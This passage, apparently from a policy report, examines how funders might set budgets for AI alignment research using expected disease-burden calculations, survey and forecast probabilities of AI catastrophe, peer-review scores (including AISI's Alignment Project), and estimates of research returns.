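Health funders have come closest with pandemic preparedness. According to the foreword to the 2023 paper, its estimates were essential to a framework for allocating money for pandemic risk and surveillance. The Center for Global Development prepared the framework with part of Ginkgo Bioworks as a contribution to discussions about the Pandemic Fund, an international fund for preparedness. The foreword contains no claim that the fund adopted it, and surveillance is different from research. According to REPPARE, an earlier model from the same group was also one of two main sources for a G20 panel's conclusion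 in 2021 that pandemic risk was rising quickly. The panel recommended investing $171 billion over five years.

The Global Burden of Disease study counts only people who have died or fallen ill. A 2016 blog post, *Potential Additions to the Global Burden of Disease Study*, proposed adding pandemics as a yearly average. It multiplied a 3 percent yearly chance of a pandemic by 62 million deaths and about 50 years of life per death to get 92 million DALYs a year, almost as many as malaria and neglected tropical diseases combined. But the 3 percent covers the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, while the 62 million deaths are an estimate for a repeat of 1918 alone. A 1 percent chance would give about 31 million DALYs a year. The post's author had no background in public health and called the numbers rough. No medical research funder seems to have adopted expected burden as a rule for dividing its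 budget.

### The sum for AI

The calculation for AI assumes a 1 percent chance that an AI catastrophe kills all 340 million Americans within the next 20 years. That probability is a placeholder, chosen for easy arithmetic.

1. Spread the risk evenly: 1% / 20 = 0.05% a year.
2. Multiply by the population: 0.0005 × 340 million = 170,000 expected deaths a year.
3. Multiply by the years each person loses, taken as 40: 170,000 × 40 = 6.8 million DALYs a year.

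Dividing by 20 ignores the compounding of yearly risks, but the exact method gives a similar figure of 171,000 deaths. The assumption of 40 years of life lost per death affects the result more. The average American is 38 or 39 years old, and the Global Burden of Disease study's life table for 2010 gives someone of that age about 48 more years, which would raise the burden to about 8.2 million DALYs. The rest of the calculation uses the lower figure.

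At 6.8 million DALYs, AI would rank above diabetes and below ischaemic heart disease. Its expected deaths would be about 2.4 times the American share of the pandemic average.

The two funding rules from the previous section can be applied to this burden. The elasticity rule multiplies diabetes funding of $1,099 million by (6.8 million / 4.46 million)^0.546 = 1.259, which gives about $1.4 billion a year. The average rule multiplies 6.8 million DALYs by $313, which gives about $2.1 billion. For a recorded burden of 10,000 DALYs, the same rules gave $39 million and $3 million.

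The elasticity figure falls to about $830 million if the calculation starts from the middle of the fitted line instead of from diabetes. The average rule assumes that the money for AI would be new. If it had to come from the same $23.7 billion, the average would fall from $313 to $287 per DALY, and AI would get about $1.95 billion.

The choice between the rules matters less than it did for a small burden, because 6.8 million DALYs falls within the range of real diseases. The probability matters far more:

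| Chance over 20 years | Expected US deaths a year | DALYs a year | Elasticity rule | Average rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17,000 | 680,000 | $390 million | $210 million |
| 1% | 170,000 | 6.8 million | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 10% | 1.7 million | 68 million | $4.9 billion | $21 billion |

At 10 percent, AI's expected burden is close to the combined burden of all the diseases in the 2019 comparison. The average rule would then give AI nearly half of NIH's budget, but neither rule was meant for a burden that large.

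The pandemic researchers had data on outbreaks of many sizes, and the frequent small ones fix one end of their curve. The AI calculation has only one event, a catastrophe that kills 340 million people, with a yearly probability of 0.05 percent. Its exceedance curve is therefore flat at 0.05 percent from one death to 340 million, and the whole average comes from an event that would happen once or never. More years of data could gradually correct an error in the pandemic curve, but years without an AI catastrophe would provide only weak evidence about a 0.05 percent yearly risk, especially if AI systems kept changing.

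### What the sum leaves out

The placeholder counts only the death of everyone. A catastrophe that killed 1 percent of Americans would add only 17,000 expected deaths, or a tenth of the total, even at ten times the yearly probability. Outcomes in which people survive are harder to include. If AI systems took control of a country and left its population healthy, the loss might be enormous, but it would add no DALYs.

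It also counts only Americans. Applying the same probability to the world's 8 billion people gives 4 million expected deaths a year, more than the 2.5 million for pandemics. As with malaria, a funder could defend counting or excluding harm abroad.

DALY tables omit people who have not been born. This makes little difference for most diseases, since others will be born whether or not a particular patient recovers. Human extinction would prevent every later birth, so a funder who gives any weight to future people would estimate a much larger harm from it than one who counts only people already born.

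Economists usually discount future harm, giving it less weight the further away it is. If the AI risk is the same every year, discounting does not change the ranking, because it shrinks the burdens of AI and diabetes by the same proportion. The ranking can change if the risk comes late. Suppose the whole 1 percent falls in the twentieth year. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, AI's discounted burden over the 20 years is about 75 million DALYs, against 66 million for diabetes. At 7 percent, diabetes ranks higher, with 47 million against 35 million for AI.

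The largest omission from expected burden is whether research can reduce the harm. A nearby exploding star with the same probability of killing everyone would have the same expected burden, so this method would assign it the same $1.4 billion or $2.1 billion, although no research could stop it. Burden figures for diseases also omit this, which is why NIH considers scientific opportunity separately. But funders can look at decades of diabetes trials to see what research has achieved, and pandemic planners can point to vaccines. Alignment researchers can show that their methods make present systems behave better, but nobody has yet measured how much that lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

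## Choosing a probability of AI catastrophe

The 1 percent in the previous calculation was a placeholder. To replace it, a funder could use surveys of AI researchers, panels of risk specialists, forecasting tournaments or government assessments. Estimates from these sources differ by a factor of a hundred or more, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

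### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its main question on catastrophe is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023 gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

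AI Impacts ran the newest edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10 percent) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median probability was now 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1 percent and another quarter at or above 25 percent.

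The doubling of the median probably overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5 and 10, so the median can jump when only a few people change their answers. The mean rose by about two points.

The low response rate is a bigger problem, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer. In an extreme case of this, the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a similar question before it began, and the mean answer was 50.5 percent. AI Impacts' respondents are not that self-selected, but nobody knows what the 90 percent who didn't respond would have said. AI Impacts points out in its *FAQ* that 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few people gave up halfway, but that figure doesn't cover those who never started. The sample probably also has too few researchers from the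 leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for names.

Wording matters too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how the survey frames its question. AI Impacts can reply that it used four wordings in 2023, with a median of 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. But all four ask directly about catastrophe, so their similar results don't rule out an effect from raising the subject. Other questions in the 2024 survey were very sensitive to wording. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

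Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. Someone can give catastrophe a 10 percent chance and still worry more about other things, but the finding raises some doubt about how firmly people hold that estimate.

Asking AI models instead of researchers doesn't help, because the models are probably repeating reports of the researcher surveys in their training text. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey question to 241 models and got a median of 10.0 percent, with far less disagreement than among researchers.

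### A panel of risk specialists

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run in late 2025. For each risk they knew about on a list of 24, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause by 2030.

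The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if organizations and governments continue as they are. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5 percent. Misalignment, the risk closest to the subject of alignment research, averaged about 17 percent. That fell to 9 percent in a scenario where companies and governments take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

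These figures rest on a broad definition of "catastrophic." An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy. At the usual $10 million per expected death, $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths, so the financial threshold is a hundred times lower than the death threshold. Saeri and colleagues concede that their thresholds may not be equivalent. The broad definition helps explain why environmental harm from AI, such as from its energy use, also stayed above 10 percent in the scenario with extra measures.

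Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and some had nominated themselves for the study. People who specialize in a risk may be unusually worried about it. The researchers warn against combining the 18 risks into one large probability because the same event could count under several of them.

### Forecasters and governments

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, spent months trying to persuade each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, reports their estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median was 3 percent, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and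 three quarters of them gave 1 percent or less.

Superforecasters deserve more trust on ordinary political questions, but most of their practice is on events that happen within a few years. Few people in either group changed their minds during the tournament. It took place before the rapid AI progress of the past four years, which could have changed either group's views.

Governments have produced less that a funder could put into a formula. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave society exposed. This describes a funder's position fairly but doesn't supply a probability. Some governments also keep risk registers, which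 place hazards in bands of likelihood and impact, but the bands are usually too wide for this purpose. If a register put the probability of human extinction from AI between 1 and 5 percent over 20 years, the expected burden could be from 6.8 million to 34 million DALYs a year.

### What each number measures

| Estimate | Harm | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 survey | Extinction or similar loss of power | No end date | 10% (median) |
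| Delphi panel, misalignment | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar | Five years | About 17% (mean) |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

The highest probability in the table implies the smallest burden, at least if the harm only just meets the definition. Suppose misalignment has a 17 percent chance of killing a million people worldwide within five years. That is 34,000 expected deaths a year. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so about 1,450 of those deaths would be American. At 40 DALYs per death, that is 58,000 DALYs a year. The placeholder burden was more than a hundred times as large.

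The researchers' 10 percent includes futures in which people survive but lose control of the world. These futures add little or nothing to a count of DALYs, but the survey question doesn't separate them from extinction, so a funder can't tell how much of the 10 percent to use.

Converting estimates from one period to another is easier. If the risk is the same every year, the tournament experts' 3 percent by 2100 becomes about 0.8 percent over 20 years, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent becomes about 0.1 percent. A constant risk is doubtful, though. Someone who expects very capable AI systems soon might put most of the 3 percent in the next two decades.

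Even careful readers can lose track of the period a probability covers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI "within the next decade" above 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but the summary at the top reads "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten.

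A low estimate may also assume that people will deal with the problem. One reader of Hanania's article suggests that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Others may expect alignment research to succeed. If so, a funder who declined to pay for the research because their estimate was low would remove part of the reason it was low. The Delphi panel partly avoids this problem by asking about two scenarios. But the gap between 17 and 9 percent covers everything that companies and governments might do, and no one asked how much of it would come from research.

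### The case against using any of them

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. They say a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory, or a good forecasting record.

Insurers price a driver's policy using the accident records of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can use physics to estimate an asteroid's effects from its size, but theory can't provide a similar estimate for AI, because the outcome depends on future technology and on how people govern it. That leaves judgement, and in their written explanations from the tournament, forecasters speculate in much the same way as everyone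 else.

The remaining consideration is the forecaster's record, which they examine with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never reports less than 1 percent. If the events are spread evenly across all probabilities, it would take something like 100 million forecasts to show that the first forecaster has the better logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. A habit of exaggerating tiny risks could therefore go unnoticed indefinitely.

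The 100 million figure is misleading because it comes from mixing a few very unlikely events with many ordinary ones. Suppose the cautious forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events that almost never happen. If those estimates were right, about three of the events should occur, and the chance that none would is only about 5 percent. A test of rare events could therefore reveal the overestimates fairly quickly. It still wouldn't show whether someone who is good at judging other rare events is also good at judging AI, which is the more important part of the argument.

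Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This seems plausible for the safety community, though the size of the effect is unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom.

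That last point makes the argument weaker against research funding than against regulation. Their main targets are limits on developing AI and on releasing models openly, which place heavy burdens on people who may reasonably reject the forecast. A research grant costs taxpayers money but doesn't restrict anyone. They do object to the idea that a 1 percent risk should lead governments to multiply their spending, which is what the expected-DALY calculation implies. They recommend policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. Research on making present AI systems follow instructions would easily pass that test, though research on controlling systems far more capable than people might not.

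### Replies

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, mainly argues that forecasters who state probabilities can be held accountable, since others can check who has predicted AI progress accurately. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI milestones, so the reply applies best to the steps leading up to a catastrophe.

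A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a better objection. If the probabilities are unreliable, nobody can be confident that the risk is low either, so a policy should be acceptable whether the risk turns out to be negligible or high. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly ask only that a policy be acceptable if the risk is negligible, although they do want policies compatible with a range of estimates.

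In practice, a funder who refuses to choose a probability and leaves AI out of the table of burdens gives it the same budget as a probability of zero would, and almost nobody on either side believes the probability is zero. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

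### Deciding without an agreed number

A funder can repeat the calculation with a range of probabilities and see what changes. The table does this with the same assumptions and funding rules as before. Assuming a constant yearly risk, 0.1 percent is about what the median superforecaster's estimate implies, and 1 percent is a little above what the median AI expert's estimate in the same tournament implies. Choosing 5 percent would mean taking the researchers' survey fairly seriously.

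| Chance over 20 years | DALYs a year | Where AI would rank | Elasticity rule | Average rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 680,000 | Below self-harm (1.9 million) | $390 million | $210 million |
| 1% | 6.8 million | Above COPD (about 5 million), below ischaemic heart disease | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 5% | 34 million | First, with about seven times the burden of COPD | $3.3 billion | $11 billion |

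As with pandemics, changing the probability affects the rank much more than it affects the budget under the elasticity rule. Raising the probability fiftyfold raises that budget only about eightfold, and even the lowest row gives hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

There is good reason to publish the whole range of probabilities rather than settle on the middle. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but its main argument is that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. A few pessimistic combinations of inputs can dominate the average while most combinations give a low risk. The average is still the right figure for calculating expected burden. A funder who thinks 0.1 percent and 5 percent equally likely should expect 17 million DALYs a year, half the figure for 5 percent,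 because the burden at 5 percent is so much larger than at 0.1 percent.

Another approach is to work out the decision thresholds before arguing about the probability, as recommended by a doctoral researcher quoted in the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. With these assumptions, each percentage point of risk over 20 years adds 6.8 million DALYs a year, so AI's burden overtakes that of self-harm at 0.28 percent and that of diabetes at 0.66 percent. The funder then needs to know only whether the risk is above 0.66 percent, which is easier than estimating the risk itself. However, the tournament's two groups disagree on this, with the experts at about 0.8 percent and the superforecasters at about 0.1 percent. A funder can also calculate how small a cut in the risk would repay the cost of the research.

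The last option is to limit the worst regret. For each possible budget, the funder works out how much worse it would be than the best choice under each probability, then picks the budget whose largest loss is smallest. Suppose the probability is either 0.1 percent or 5 percent, and the elasticity rule correctly sets the best budget at $390 million or $3.3 billion respectively. If overspending by a dollar is as bad as underspending by a dollar, the funder picks the midpoint, about $1.9 billion. If underspending is ten times as bad, the funder picks about $3.1 billion.

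The rule is attractive because the funder doesn't have to say how likely each probability is. But the result depends entirely on the two ends of the range. Replacing 5 percent with 10 percent moves the midpoint to about $2.6 billion, so people who disagree about the probability could end up disagreeing about which estimates are too extreme to include.

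## Ranking by peer-review score

Peer reviewers only compare the proposals in front of them, so they don't need a probability of catastrophe. That makes peer-review scoring much easier to apply to alignment research than ranking by expected burden, and AISI has already scored more than 800 proposals this way.

### How NIH scores an application

For most research grants due since January 25, 2025, study sections follow NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, in which NIH sorted five older criteria into three factors:

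- importance of the research, which covers significance and innovation, scored from 1 to 9;
- rigor and feasibility, meaning whether the methods are sound and the team can finish on time, also scored from 1 to 9;
- expertise and resources, which reviewers judge only as sufficient or not, explaining any gap.

Reviewers used to score the investigators and their institutions too. NIH ended this to keep reputation from having too much influence.

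Each reviewer also scores overall impact, defined as the likelihood that the project will exert "a sustained, powerful influence on the research field(s) involved". This score isn't an average of the factor scores, and an application can do well without being strong on every factor.

Suppose 20 members vote on an application's overall impact, and 12 give a 2, six give a 3 and two give a 4. The average is 2.5, which NIH reports as 25. If the application ranks 12th among the 150 that the panel has recently reviewed, its percentile is 100 × (12 − 0.5) / 150 = 7.7, which NIH rounds up to 8. Percentiles correct for panels that score generously, but they also give a panel with 150 excellent applications the same spread as a panel with 150 mediocre ones.

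To clear a backlog from the 2025 lapse in federal funding, NIH panels have recently discussed only the top 30 to 35 percent of applications, instead of about half, according to UCSF's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*. Panels label the middle third "competitive but not discussed", and NIH can still fund those applications.

NIH may also stop reporting the scores. *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes* (Cobb, 2026) describes a plan to label the top 25 percent of applications "most competitive," the next 25 percent "competitive," and the rest "not discussed." Reviewers would still enter scores, but applicants, program staff and advisory councils would not see them. NIH took comments on the plan until October 13, 2026.

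The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that panels would then only screen applications for eligibility, leaving administrators to choose among those that passed. Jon Lorsch, NIH's deputy director for extramural research, says NIH's wider funding strategy makes peer review more important, because staff have to read the critiques instead of relying on a number. Both could be partly right. But if NIH funds about 13 percent of applications, roughly half of the "most competitive" group would go unfunded, and staff would have no scores to help them decide which ones to fund.

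A proposal with a strong score and a director's approval may still not be funded. A former NIH official told NPR's *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026) that awards she had signed were later stopped because the health department, the White House or its budget office had flagged them.

### Whether scores predict results

In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest test of NIH scores, in *Science*. They followed more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 and counted the resulting papers, citations and patents. Grants with better scores had better outcomes, even after the researchers controlled for each investigator's publications, earlier grants, institution and career stage. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7 percent fewer publications, 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact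 publications and 14 percent fewer follow-on patents.

Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalyzed the data a year later in *eLife*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, since NIH now funds few applications with worse scores. Among these grants, they found that percentiles were a poor predictor of productivity.

The two results are compatible. With a sample this large, researchers can detect a modest difference in averages even when the outcomes of grants with identical scores vary enormously, but that difference is little help in choosing between two particular applications. Neither study could include rejected applications, so we can't tell what NIH missed by rejecting them.

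Citations would also be a worse measure of success for alignment research than for medicine. Researchers will cite a training method heavily if it makes chatbots more useful, whether or not it reduces the risk of catastrophe. A careful demonstration that a popular safety technique fails on more capable systems might get less attention but matter more.

In a study reported in 1981, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon tested whether reviewers agree with each other by sending new reviewers 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had already judged. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions. Since NSF had funded half of the proposals, tossing a coin would have reversed half. They concluded that a proposal's fate depended about equally on its merits and on the luck of who reviewed it.

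Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found even less agreement in 2018. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 cancer research applications under NIH's procedure, and ratings of the same application were, on average, no more alike than ratings of different applications. However, all 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding, and reviewers would probably have agreed more if the sample had included weak ones.

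The evidence closest to alignment research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2021, its organizers gave 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept a paper in 23 percent of cases, compared with about 35 percent if they had chosen at random. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. These were finished papers, and reviewers probably agree even less about proposals, which describe work that nobody has done yet.

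Panels can usually tell strong proposals from weak ones, but not the best from the very good. The Society for Neuroscience defends the use of scores but concedes that they may not separate two closely ranked applications. Some funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, draw lots when a panel can't separate the last few candidates. This weakness matters more as money gets tighter, because the cutoff moves up into the group that panels are worst at ranking.

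### The size of the pool

Even perfectly accurate scores would only rank proposals within one pool, and the share that gets funded can change from year to year. In fiscal year 2025, NIH's success rate fell from about 20 percent to about 13 percent, according to *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by a scientist who sits on NIH panels. NIH had funded nearly every application at about the 9th percentile or better, but that cutoff moved to the 4th. The blogger mostly blames multi-year funding, in which NIH pays for several years of a grant up front and so has less left for new ones.

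Under the earlier practice, the hypothetical application at the 8th percentile would almost certainly have won a grant. In 2025, with the same reviewers and score, it might well have lost. NIH's total budget also hardly changed, since Congress rejected the administration's proposed 41 percent cut for the following year and kept spending level.

The definition of overall impact adds to the problem because reviewers judge a project's influence on its own field. A project that transforms a tiny field can therefore earn a 1, as can one that transforms diabetes research. The framework includes disease burden only as something reviewers may consider when judging whether a study plans to recruit suitable participants.

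### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money came from public bodies, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA, and from private partners such as Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

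Applying took little effort at first. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asked for up to 500 words on the problem and proposed solution, 500 on deliverables and a timeline, and 200 explaining the budget, plus up to five relevant earlier publications or products. Applicants had six weeks. AISI planned to announce the first results seven days after the deadline, and if it kept to that schedule, it assessed more than 100 applications a day.

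AISI published no weights for its five criteria, two of which differ noticeably from NIH's. The relevance criterion requires a proposal to address the programme's own aims, so reviewers don't have to decide whether alignment matters more than other subjects. AISI also asks for a track record, whereas NIH has stopped scoring investigators. The track-record requirement is slightly at odds with AISI's invitation to researchers new to the subject.

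Each of the 101 shortlisted teams then had four weeks to develop a full application with a research sponsor assigned by AISI. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, the final panel was independent of these sponsors, but each funder could also score applications by its own criteria. NIH applicants have no such sponsor, and those who fail usually revise their applications themselves, using the reviewers' critiques. The sponsors' help makes the final scores a less direct measure of the original idea, but it seems sensible for a programme that wants to bring in newcomers.

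When each funder applies its own criteria, an applicant effectively enters several funding pools at once. The Canadian research institute CIFAR, for example, put $1 million into the project, and *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year. Separate criteria also give AI companies some say in which research on products like theirs gets their money.

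Independent review is difficult in a small field. Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and his non-profit, LawZero, won a grant. AISI's published procedure gives the board no role in choosing winners, but the experts who could judge these proposals must overlap heavily with the people who write them.

AISI announced the 60 winners in February 2026. According to the UK government, the winners came from eight countries and the applicants from 42. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among their fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying, among other things, how designers could influence an AI system's behavior by choosing what it remembers and forgets. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes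 follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it produces. Another Stanford project, led by Ben Van Roy, aims to describe mathematically how training can produce a dangerous misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

Reviewers have no common standard for these projects. An economist can judge whether Bergemann and Morris's model is good, and a physicist can judge the training method, but hardly anyone can say with authority which of the two would reduce the risk more. Reviewers probably agree less here than a panel of cancer researchers would.

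New partners, including OpenAI (£5.6 million), Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute, had by then brought the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects. The other 27 or so depended on money that AISI announced five months after applications closed.

### Comparing success rates

| Competition | Awards and applications | Success rate |
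|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, from the first form | 60 of more than 800 | At most 7.5% |
| Alignment Project, full applications only | 60 of 101 | 59% |
| AISI's Systemic Safety grants | 20 of more than 300 | At most 6.7% |
| NIH, fiscal year 2025 | Not given | About 13% |
| NIH, preceding years | Not given | About 20% |

AISI's Systemic Safety grants, which funded work on resilience rather than alignment, were about as hard to win as its alignment grants. Both look much harder to win than NIH grants. But an NIH application takes far more work than AISI's first form, and that work must discourage people with only a vague idea. Also, more than half of the teams that reached AISI's full application won a grant.

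A funder could try to use these figures to set a budget by matching another funder's success rate. To match NIH's 13 percent, AISI would have had to fund 104 of the 800 proposals, which at £450,000 each would have cost about £47 million. Matching NIH's earlier 20 percent would have taken 160 grants and £72 million.

The 20 percent rule is a poor way to set a budget because the number of applications doesn't measure how much the work is worth. If AISI had asked everyone for a full proposal at the start and only 300 teams had applied, the rule would have produced 60 grants and £27 million, exactly what AISI had. More money also attracts more applicants, which would lower the success rate and seem to justify a further increase.

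### The same proposal in different pools

Without funding set aside for alignment, an alignment proposal would usually go to a general computer science panel. At NSF, the main public funder of American computer science, reviewers judge a proposal's intellectual merit and its broader benefits to society. A project on detecting deception in AI systems might compete with work on databases or computer vision, and its relevance to alignment would not by itself raise its score.

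Some panel members may reject the premise. A quarter of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave catastrophe a probability of 1 percent or less, so a panel of 12 similar people would have about three members who share that view. They could still admire the methods, but they would have less reason to call the problem important. Applicants can avoid this objection by describing the same experiments as reliability research, but then the funder's records may not show that it funded any alignment research.

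Projects that combine distant fields are also at a disadvantage. Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua examined more than 18,000 proposals to the Australian Research Council and found in 2016 that the more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to win funding. Many of AISI's 60 projects would probably count as interdisciplinary.

In a later study of NIH, Li found that reviewers were better informed about proposals in their own area but also biased in favor of them. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Alignment specialists might similarly notice flaws that outsiders miss, while being too generous in judging whether an approach could ever work.

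The pool's effect doesn't depend on any of these biases. Suppose an alignment proposal gets an average score of 2.5 from every panel, and each panel funds proposals strictly in order of score.

| Pool | Proposals | Better scores than 2.5 | Grants available | Success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General computer science | 100 | 29 | 20 | 20% | Rejected |
| General computer science, with half as much money again | 100 | 29 | 30 | 30% | Funded |
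| Alignment set-aside | 400 | 24 | 30 | 7.5% | Funded |
| Alignment set-aside, with half the money | 400 | 24 | 15 | 3.75% | Rejected |

The proposal wins funding in the set-aside but not in the general pool, even though fewer than one in 13 applicants succeeds in the set-aside, compared with one in five in the general pool. The set-aside has many more applicants, but fewer of their proposals are better than this one, so choosing the competition with the higher success rate would have been a mistake.

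Real alignment researchers may not have the choice for now. In February 2026 AISI expected to open a second round that summer. By August the project's website said that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. The 41 teams that AISI shortlisted and then turned down can't simply improve their proposals and try again, as a rejected NIH applicant could. They will have to apply to other public programmes or a general panel, where their first-round scores won't count.

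## Estimating what the research returns

Economists who estimate the returns on research try to make comparisons that peer review can't, such as between £27 million for alignment and £27 million for cancer research. Most either count outputs such as papers, patents and drugs, or relate research spending to later growth or health.

### Counting papers, patents and drugs

SSTI, an American non-profit that promotes science-based economic growth, summarizes a study of 365,380 grants that NIH made between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4 percent of them led directly to a patent, but about 30.8 percent produced research that a private company's patent later cited.

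These counts don't show that the grants caused the patents, because NIH may spend more in fields where companies are about to make discoveries anyway. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, addressed this by studying applications close to NIH's funding cutoff, since an application just above it is much like one just below. In some years an unusually large share of a research area's borderline applications scored above the cutoff, so the area received a windfall that had little to do with its promise. The researchers compared how many patents companies filed in areas with larger and smaller windfalls.

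An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more private patents, more than half of them for diseases other than the one NIH was paying to study. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from about zero to 5.3. The researchers converted it into money as follows:

1. An extra $10 million leads to 0.054 more patents on approved drugs.
2. Each approved drug has about eight patents, so this is 0.054 / 8 = 0.00675 of a drug.
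3. A new drug earns about $3.47 billion in sales over its lifetime, so the extra sales come to about $23.4 million.

That is $2.34 in sales for each dollar of funding. Azoulay and colleagues decline to call this a rate of return, partly because the figure omits research that changes medical practice without producing a patent. Sales can also understate what a drug is worth to patients.

The same steps would give alignment research very little credit, because preventing a catastrophe generates no sales. An analyst could still count its commercial benefits. Customers may buy AI products they would otherwise not trust, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes the similar point that safety research can help systems follow users' instructions. Companies may also save on supervision. Suppose a company's staff spend two minutes checking each of the million tasks its AI agents do in a year.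 At $60 an hour, the checking costs $2 million. A training method that let them check only half of the tasks would save $1 million a year.

However, the company has a good reason to pay for that method itself. A public funder should take credit only for benefits that private research would not have produced, and nobody has an equivalent of NIH's windfalls for measuring those benefits in AI. Counting sales would also rank work on today's products at the top and research on controlling systems far more capable than people at the bottom, because nobody sells such systems yet.

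### Relating research spending to growth

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid tracing individual discoveries. They imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then carries on with the same projects. It saves a year's research budget, but in every later year it is poorer by one year's growth. The benefit per dollar is then

(g / r) / (x / y)

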